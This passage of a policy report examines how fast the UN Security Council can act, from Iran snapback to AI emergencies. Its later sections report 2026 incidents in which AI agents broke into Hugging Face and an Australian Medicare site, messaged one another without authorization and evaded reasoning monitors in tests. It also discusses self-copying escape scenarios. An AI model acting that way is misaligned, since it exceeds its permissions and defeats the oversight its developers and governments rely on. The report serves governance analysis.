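Seventeen days before the notice, Russia's acting UN representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy (2025), set out its case in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. He argued that a state could notify the Council only after completing the JCPOA's dispute procedure. The Joint Commission had never agreed to start that procedure, and the participants had never settled when its time limits began or how a complaint moved from one stage to the next. He added that the Europeans had gone along with US sanctions and in October 2023 had kept sanctions of their own that they had promised to lift. He also said that a state that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it, and that Iran's breaches were a lawful response to the US withdrawal.

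China and Iran take the same position. Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) also argues that the September votes showed no consensus on whether the notice was valid. Russia says that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council then stopped considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

The three European governments answer that they used the dispute procedure and that the JCPOA's coordinator confirmed this in January 2020 (German Foreign Office, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2025). They then negotiated for years, and Iran refused compromise packages in March and August 2022. Paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notice from a participant that "believes" Iran has seriously failed to comply. France says it never violated the deal.

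Russia's strongest objection is procedural, because the three governments suspended the dispute process and never formally finished it. But in paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's procedures, and the years of talks gave Iran far more time than the 35 days in the deal. The argument about expiry depends on the notice being invalid. Under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned, and on the European reading they had returned three weeks before the expiry date. Iran's point about consensus is weak, since the negotiators designed snapback to work without it.

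The European reading therefore seems better, though no court has ruled on it. But Polyanskiy identifies a real flaw in Resolution 2231, which contains no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time. The Council could still lift them by an ordinary vote, but France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto that even if Iran complied fully.

### Sanctions without a committee

Snapback restored the old resolutions on Iran but not the committee that had run the sanctions. The Council normally has a committee of all fifteen members for each set of sanctions. In 2016 it closed the one for Iran, known as the 1737 committee after the resolution that created it, by leaving it off the annual list. Resolution 2231 has no provision for reviving it. Sievers and Daws pointed out this gap in 2020 and presumed that the committee would return with the sanctions. On the day of the snapback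 notice, Security Council Report reported some analysts' warning that China and Russia might hold up the choice of a chair.

They did hold it up, and the dispute left every Council committee without an agreed chair in 2026. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

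The Iran committee's regular 90-day report to the Council was due in March 2026. The United States, which held the presidency, arranged a meeting on Iran. Russia and China objected that no committee existed, but the members voted eleven to two to meet anyway, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (UN Press, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). A vote on the agenda ended the same way on 27 October (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). Russia and China could not veto either meeting.

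China and Russia had more power over the panel of experts due to investigate violations. The UN Secretariat proposed eight experts in April, and the two countries rejected them all, according to diplomats who spoke to The National. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September unless the Council renewed it. On 17 September eleven members voted for a US draft to extend it by a year, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but China and Russia vetoed it, so the panel ended without ever having had any members.

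Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had no legal basis. Jennifer Locetta, the US deputy ambassador, said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Legal objections and a wish to hide such cooperation are both plausible motives for the veto, since accepting the panel would have meant accepting snapback, and the United States claims that Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025.

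Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions still bound every state. The veto ended the panel but not the sanctions, because the panel's mandate needed the Council to renew it, while the sanctions last until the Council votes to end them. Russia and China could block anything that needed a new agreement, including the renewal.

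The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants an independent group of states to monitor the sanctions on Iran from outside the Council. The precedent is the team that the United States and its allies set up after Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate in March 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it can't add names to the UN's list or grant exemptions.

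The sanctions have not brought the inspectors back either. On 27 October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was allowing verification only at the Bushehr power plant, and that the agency could not check 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had already withdrawn its inspectors after the attacks of June 2025, so snapback did not cause the loss of access.

### Troops on call

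In 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which represents the permanent members' armed forces, to work out principles for supplying it with the forces foreseen in Article 43 of the Charter. The committee reported 41 draft articles in April 1947, but its members agreed on only 25. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to supply equal forces, so that none would dominate. The others wanted contributions of comparable overall value but different kinds, since the United States had far more ships and aircraft. The members also disagreed about where the forces should be based and how soon they should go home, and the United States wanted a much larger total than the Soviet Union did. The talks stopped in 1948.

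Article 43 forces would have shortened the search for troops. A 1945 US law would have let the president supply the agreed forces without returning to Congress each time. But the Council would still have had to vote before using them, and a permanent member could have vetoed their use against itself or an ally.

In the 1990s the UN tried a looser system. Governments listed units they might lend for peacekeeping and kept the right to refuse each request. The first serious test was the search for troops to enlarge UNAMIR in Rwanda in 1994. Boutros-Ghali wrote in January 1995 that none of the 19 governments with troops on standby had agreed to contribute.

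The list kept growing, and by 2000 it covered 147,900 people from 87 countries. But the Brahimi panel on peacekeeping found that governments refused requests for military units far more often than they agreed. In 2015 the UN replaced the list with a register that ranks units by readiness. At the highest level, a government pledges to deploy a unit within 60 days of a request, twice the panel's 30-day target for a traditional mission.

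In December 1996, Denmark, Austria, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden went further and agreed to form the Multinational Stand-by High Readiness Brigade for UN Operations, or SHIRBRIG. It was to have 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers, ready to deploy within 15 to 30 days for up to six months. A small permanent staff near Copenhagen planned and trained together, which UN missions seldom have time to do.

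SHIRBRIG deployed as a force only once, to monitor the ceasefire between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Council authorized up to 4,200 troops on 15 September 2000, and the brigade's personnel began arriving about two months later. After that, it mostly lent planners and staff officers to other missions, including those in Liberia and Sudan. Its members closed it in 2009. Each government had always decided case by case whether to take part, and by then several had soldiers in Afghanistan or had promised them to the European Union's rapid-reaction units.

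The French-led force in Rwanda and the Australian-led force in East Timor arrived much sooner because France and Australia had already decided to go, whereas SHIRBRIG's members had agreed only to consider going.

### Promises not to veto

In 2013 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Under his proposal, fifty states could ask the Secretary-General to determine whether such crimes were taking place. Fabius exempted cases that touched a permanent member's vital national interests, and a government could probably have used that exemption whenever it wanted to veto. In 2015 France and Mexico opened a political declaration for signature, and about 100 states now support it. France also pledged not to use its veto in such cases.

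The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), a group of smaller states seeking to reform the Council's working methods, launched a code of conduct in October 2015. Signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution on timely and decisive action to end or prevent genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code has no exemption for vital interests and covers both elected and permanent members. By 2022 about 120 states had signed, including France and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither initiative.

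Neither promise is known to have changed a vote. France and the United Kingdom had long ago stopped using the veto, so their pledges required little change. Fourteen of Russia's eighteen vetoes on Syria came after the code's launch, and the United States has vetoed several drafts on Gaza. A pledge may still make it harder for France or the United Kingdom to return to the veto, but nobody can count the vetoes they never considered as a result.

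Even if Russia had signed the code, it would not have settled the hardest cases. Each signatory judges for itself whether crimes are occurring and whether a draft is credible. Russia denied that Syria's government had carried out the 2017 sarin attack, so it could have called the draft on that attack unfounded. Signatories may also abstain, and enough abstentions defeat a draft.

### What each device shortens

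The table compares the devices with the steps a Council response must go through, from the alert to the arrival of people on the ground.

| Device | What it shortens | What others can still obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Negotiation and the vote on punishment | Carrying out the punishment |
| Snapback | Drafting, negotiation and the vote, to 30 days after notice | The choice of a chair and experts, renewal of the panel, compliance by states that reject the notice |
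| Article 43 forces (never agreed) | The search for troops | The vote |
| Standby lists and SHIRBRIG | Planning, and sometimes the search for troops | The vote, and each government's decision to send soldiers |
| Veto pledges | Negotiation and the vote, if permanent members keep them | Everything, because three permanent members have not signed |

No device shortens the first step, because each starts only after a government or an international body decides to raise the alarm. Snapback speeds up the middle of the process the most, but it doesn't provide troops, and a similar rule for the use of force would still need a state willing to send them. Standby forces could solve this problem only if governments gave up the right to refuse, which they have declined to do since 1945.

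The permanent members are most likely to accept a default rule when it brings them an immediate benefit. In 2015, Russia and China accepted snapback to get a deal that lifted the existing sanctions on Iran, even though they wanted to protect Iran and knew snapback could be used against it. Nobody offered the Soviet Union a comparable gain in 1946, and China, Russia and the United States would gain nothing from a pledge on atrocities that limits only their own power.

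## How quickly could a dangerous AI situation develop?

Snapback restores sanctions 30 days after a government gives notice, but that government must first know enough to give it. An AI emergency could be unusually hard to detect. In the two best-documented AI incidents of 2026, the break-ins took hours or days, but governments could not have known for 10 days in one case and 83 days in the other whose AI was responsible.

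An AI emergency could go from first alarm to lasting harm in hours, weeks or years. No AI incident so far has threatened international peace. A government has until the harm becomes irreversible to decide, minus the time it takes to find out about the emergency. A slow emergency that a company doesn't notice can therefore leave less time than a fast one that everybody can see.

| Situation | What governments would have to decide | Time until lasting harm (rough estimate) |
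|---|---|---|
| AI agents act outside their developer's control | Which computers to shut down or disconnect, in which countries, and who may inspect them | Hours to weeks |
| A company or state comes close to an intelligence explosion | Whether to stop or slow the work, and who may check that it has stopped | Months or years, or weeks on the fastest assumptions |
| A hostile group misuses a powerful model | How to cut off its access, and whether to act against the group or a state that shelters it | Hours for a cyberattack, weeks or months for a biological one |

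### Agents outside their developer's control

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions on its own, such as running code or using websites. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

The best-known case began in July 2026, while OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was testing its models. From 11 to 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the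 activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message between agents to 12 May, 60 days before the intrusion. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was.

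In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its staff had documented it by 12 August. They waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. Nobody read the email until the next afternoon. Officials confirmed the fault and took the website offline on 15 September, and a minister's staff told the prime minister's office on 19 September.

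Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, while the Security Council was meeting on AI (The Indian Express). The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July (day 0) | 19 June (day 0) |
| Authorities hear of a break-in | By 16 July (day 5), with no culprit | 10 September (day 83) |
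| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| Authorities can know whose agents did it | 21 July (day 10) | 10 September (day 83) |
| Head of government hears | Not reported | 19 September (day 92) |
| Public learns whose agents did it | 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 97) |

### Where the days went

American police could have started investigating the Hugging Face intrusion on day 5, but for five more days no government could have known which company to order to stop. The agents had left Hugging Face's systems by then, but kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

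In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister, so most of the 92 days passed inside the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach, and that it had learned to report even partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

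Nine days is still a long time for a government that already has the facts in writing. The delay was partly because officials rated the incident as low-impact and OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had read patients' records. Officials would probably have passed on a message about a serious danger faster, but only after somebody had opened it.

AI incidents are often disclosed long after they begin. The company Manifold Security counted 59 published incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents did harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the count leaves out incidents that companies have not yet noticed or disclosed, just as the Council's median wait leaves out crises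 in which it authorized nothing.

By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and the company had found or disclosed most of them months later (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident that was only a few weeks old, which is some sign of improvement.

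OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it has set no deadline for complex ones (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The Hugging Face intrusion would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the targets leave out the cases that governments most need to hear about. In October three US agencies published ten practices, also voluntary, for handling rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

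### Were these incidents a loss of control?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says OpenAI lost control of a big part of its computing infrastructure in July. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

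That is true of the days before OpenAI noticed. But its staff began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert, and on 28 July the company said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that developers can be slow to notice what their agents are doing, but much weaker evidence that they can't stop the agents once they notice.

Governments would face a harder problem if agents copied themselves to computers that their developer does not run. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional company whose safety staff fear that their new model could soon do this. If this happened, someone would have to decide which data centres to disconnect, possibly in several countries, and what to do if an operator or a government refused. They would also have to decide how much disruption to accept, since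 the same computers might also serve banks or hospitals.

Nobody has measured how long such a spread would take. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached several groups of servers, so agents might need only days to spread. But a large model can spread only to computers powerful enough to run it, and their owners might notice the unauthorized use. If the agents spread within a week and governments took even ten days to find out, governments would be too late to prevent the spread and could only decide how to clean up.

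Incident counts are weak evidence of how close a dangerous AI situation is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. It tracks reported incidents, and people probably report more of them when the subject is in the news.

### Close to an intelligence explosion

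An intelligence explosion might do no visible damage at first. A company's models would start improving much faster because the models were doing the research. Governments would have to decide whether to make the company stop, who could verify that it had stopped, and what to tell rival states that might otherwise speed up their own work. The strongest evidence would be test results and research records that only the company held. In the fictional case, the new model speeds up research tenfold, and the most worried employees don't know whom to contact in government.

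In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated how fast AI would progress once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. They assumed that the number of computer chips stays fixed, so that all progress comes from better software. They put the chance of more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, happening in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

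Their result depends heavily on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. They measured this with a number, *r*, which is how many times the software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Better software lets the same chips do more research. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the rate of research, the time for one doubling compared with the one before is:

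2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1, in which case the explosion dies out. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for *r* was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also guessed that full automation would initially speed up software progress about 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32 times.

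Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every eight months (240 days). An eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to 30 days. The table shows the times for later doublings, calculated from the formula. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient, which would take more than six years at the ordinary pace.

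| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 days | 85 days | More than a thousand years |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 27 days | 188 days |
| 3.6 | 30 days | 18 days | 76 days |

This simplified calculation leaves out two things that would slow progress, the waste when many researchers work on the same problem and software getting close to its limits. With the central guess, governments would have about six months from the moment of full automation. If they found out after 70 days, the median delay for agent incidents, they would have about four months left. At the top of the range they would have six days.

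In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress, not only in software, within a few years. New weapons and new ways to seize power would then arrive in quick succession. If a century of change took ten years, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would correspond to about 31 hours. Leaders might therefore have very little time to respond, but the comparison assumes that factories, laboratories and armies could keep up with new ideas, and they would probably be slower.

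The main objection to a fast intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers would be little use if they all had to wait for the same computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests this with data from four AI developers. In one version of the analysis, researchers could largely replace computing power, which would allow an explosion. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could not. The question is still open because no company has ever had a huge research staff and a small, fixed supply of chips.

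Forecasters also disagree about how close AI is to doing all the research. More than 20 researchers wrote in a paper that tentative extrapolations suggested AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported in September 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam wrote in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that AI models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks had not improved. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a century of progress could happen in a few years, but it applies less to software research inside one company, which can adopt its own tools at once.

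In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, according to thezvi's newsletter review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The April 2025 version of the framework defined High as roughly equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required either a superhuman AI research scientist or new generations of models, each in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), for several months in a row. This is a definition and not a forecast, but at that pace a new generation could arrive in less than the 37 days the Council typically needed to authorize action in the crises where it did so.

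### Misuse by a hostile group

When a hostile group uses a model on a company's own servers, the company can see the activity and cut off the account. In November 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It did not need any government's authorization to stop the group from using Claude. The public heard about the activity about two months after Anthropic detected it.

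That option disappears if the group has its own copy of the model. It could get one by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a foreign actor does in another of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, or by downloading them if the developer has published them. Governments would then have to find the computers running the model, or the people using it, and get the host state to act. If that state refused, or was behind the theft, other governments would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage, force and doing nothing.

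The time available would depend on the weapon. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry spread to about 150 countries within days, though on the first day a researcher found a way to halt most of it. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. An international decision in the first week could have helped countries coordinate repairs, but it could not have punished anyone, because no government had publicly identified the attacker.

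Governments would probably have more time to act before a biological attack, but they would be much less certain what was happening after it. Even with an AI model's help, a group would need weeks or months to obtain materials and make a weapon, so a report from an AI company or a laboratory supplier could come in time for an ordinary police investigation. After a release, nobody would fall ill until the disease had incubated. The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States posted the first of them around 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October, about 16 days later. Anthrax does not spread easily between people, but with a contagious disease, a delay like that would take up the most valuable days for containing it.

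### What would make "within weeks" more or less likely

The best evidence about an intelligence explosion would come from inside AI developers. A crisis lasting weeks would be much more likely if several new model generations arrived only weeks apart without a large increase in chips, or if measurements showed that each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last. If developers automated most of their research and progress still followed the supply of chips, the sceptics would be right about the speed, and governments would probably have years.

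The strongest warning about rogue agents would be a confirmed case of agents running on outside computers after their developer had tried to shut them down. None of the incidents that OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed in 2026 clearly fits. Faster detection would be reassuring, but monitoring may not keep improving. OpenAI has relied on monitoring agents' written reasoning to find misbehavior, and according to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this monitoring in some tests.

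Outside observers could give the world more time to respond without slowing the technology. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, access to its internal models and systems. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. If staff from such a group had been there in late May 2026, they might have recognized the first signs of the Hugging Face intrusion more than six weeks before it happened. But the agreement covers only one company, and the evaluators' planned reports can't replace a duty to warn governments at once. Wasil and colleagues proposed going further, with government inspectors stationed inside AI companies, a hotline staffed by AI specialists, and regular drills.

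## What could the Council do in an AI emergency lasting weeks?

In an emergency of about six weeks, the Council would probably be most useful against an escaped AI system that every permanent member wanted to shut down. It could also act against an AI project in a state without a veto, if no permanent member protected that state. It could do very little about a project in the United States or China unless the government there chose to stop it. Nobody has tested these powers on AI. The Council has held five main meetings on AI since 2023 but appears to have adopted no resolution.

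### Five meetings

| Date | Presidency | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | No decision |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | No decision |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | No decision; four members issued a joint statement in December |
| 23 September 2026 | France | No decision; an informal expert group first met in November |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | No decision reported |

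In 2023 China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting. Guterres urged members there to set international guardrails without delay, but the AI resolutions he could cite came from the General Assembly, as UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* shows.

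By September 2025 the United States, under a new administration, had changed its view and rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Russia said that work in the Council would duplicate talks elsewhere in the UN. That December Slovenia, which was about to leave the Council, issued a joint statement on AI and peace. Only three other members, Denmark, France and Greece, supported it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the text.

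On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members they faced a threat that "none can contain alone". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke.

Most of these speakers' proposals concerned warning. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast incident reporting and for secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share the full record of what their agents had done. Such rules could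 have greatly shortened the 10 and 83 days that governments waited to learn whose agents were behind the two best-documented break-ins of 2026, but the Council adopted none of them.

Latvia's debate in November was broader, covering autonomous weapons, disinformation and rivalry between states. Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to verify risks, and independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He also wanted direct lines of communication between governments, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak.

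### What the permanent members want

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September 2026 meeting and compared AI with the atom in 1945. The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026) quotes him saying that "the international community must now regulate AI". France argued that AI belongs in the Council because it gives more people the expertise to carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. According to El Balad, an Egyptian news site, Barrot wrote on 30 October that the newest models were a real challenge to international peace and security.

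Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing, government access to what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents. He said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office). But Britain is seeking agreement mainly through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Around the start of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 adopt a "Manchester Compact", with quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

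China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Of the five permanent members' statements, this came closest to a plan for a crisis. Fu also attacked exclusive technology blocs that force countries to take sides, a criticism plainly aimed at Washington. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

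Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports him saying that the government already worked with AI companies on testing and had set up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". Nine days earlier, President Trump had called the claim that AI could destroy humanity a hoax (Boursorama's *IA* (2026)).

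Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua.

Two of the five members with vetoes therefore oppose international control, and a third, China, would accept it on its own terms. But all five were talking about permanent rules, so their speeches are weak evidence of how they would vote on one dangerous system. In August 2013 Russia opposed a British draft resolution on Syria's chemical weapons, but a month later it sponsored a resolution to remove them.

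### Could an AI project be a threat to the peace?

Sanctions, compulsory inspections and force normally start with a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and the Council appears never to have made one about AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, calls this question "underdeveloped". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace or set a standard of proof, so nine votes without a veto would be enough for a finding, though members would still have to agree on what the threat was.

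Council members would find it easiest to agree after an AI system had done serious harm in several countries. The Council can find a threat to international peace even if nobody caused it deliberately, as it did in 2014 over the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

The Council has also treated a dangerous capability as a threat without waiting for an attack. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it unanimously found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and it ordered every state to keep them from armed groups. France's argument about weapons expertise follows this precedent. It works well for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but less well for one that is only speeding up research.

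The Council can also treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a threat. In January 1992 it urged Libya to respond to requests to hand over two men suspected of bombing a US airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya didn't, and 70 days later the Council found that this failure was a threat and imposed sanctions. Members could similarly ask a state to let experts into an AI laboratory, then act if it refused. They would have to agree on whether the experts got in, but not on how the model worked. A refusal would be the most promising basis for a finding about a secretive project, if members moved much faster than they did over Libya.

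The hardest case would be an AI research project that has hurt nobody. Its government would call it ordinary business and cite Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs. That article makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII, so it would not protect the project once the Council had found a threat to the peace. The stronger objection is that the Council could abuse this power. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and if a disputed forecast were enough, the Council could declare a country's AI industry a threat because powerful rivals wanted to hold it back. The five permanent members could veto such a finding, so only other states would face this risk. The argument for acting early is that a "threat" is something that has not happened yet, and an escaped system might be impossible to recall by the time it had done visible harm.

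### What the Council could order

| Measure | Possible use in an AI emergency | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measures (Article 40) | Pause a project while members investigate | Ceasefire demand to Iran and Iraq, 1987 |
| Sanctions (Article 41) | Cut off chips, rented computers and network links | North Korea, 2006 |
| Inspections | Open data centres, records and staff to experts | Iraq, 1991; Syria, 2013 |
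| Duties on all states | Find and disconnect copies of a system | Terrorism, 2001 |
| Force (Article 42) | Seize or destroy a data centre | Kuwait, 1990 |

Article 40 is well suited to pausing an AI project. It lets the Council call for temporary steps to stop a situation from getting worse, without prejudice to anybody's rights or claims. A government could therefore pause a project without admitting that it was dangerous. But governments may not comply quickly, as when Iran and Iraq kept fighting for thirteen months after the Council told them to stop.

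Under Article 41 the Council can order states to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which includes the internet. States would have to obey even if doing so broke a trade agreement, because Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties. Sanctions would need a committee to run them, and in August 2026 no Council committee had an agreed chair.

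AI inspectors would need access to records as well as buildings. On 3 April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and nuclear inspectors began work there about six weeks later. That September, Iraqi forces held a team in a car park for four days because it wouldn't return documents it had found. AI inspectors would often face similar disputes, since nearly everything they needed to see would be a document or a computer file.

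Resolution 1373, the Council's 2001 order against terrorist financing, is the best model for responding to an escaped AI system because it bound every UN member, not only those under suspicion. The Council also created a committee of all fifteen of its members to monitor compliance and asked states to report within 90 days. An AI version might require every state to search for copies of the system, disconnect the computers running them and punish anyone who helped it spread. Because the Council would be addressing governments, each would need powers under its own law to make companies obey. The new resolution would also have to demand results within days, which resolution 1373 did not.

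Technology has been a sensitive subject even in the Council's counter-terrorism work. On the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about its references to particular groups and new technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

### Who would explain the danger?

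The Council has no standing source of technical advice on AI. *Aware but Unwired* lists this among five gaps, along with the difficulty of working out who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel, but the Council has no systematic way to draw on its work. The panel is also slow for an emergency lasting weeks, as it described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in September, some ten weeks later.

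New York University's researchers think that the permanent members would not agree to a new Council body on AI, so they recommend regular briefings and better use of the existing expert panels. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) goes a little further and recommends a working group that would include people from outside governments. Latvia proposed an informal expert group at the September meeting, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table*. A new informal group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, 56 days after the September meeting (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). Nobody was treating the matter as an emergency, but 56 days is longer than the crisis in the example below.

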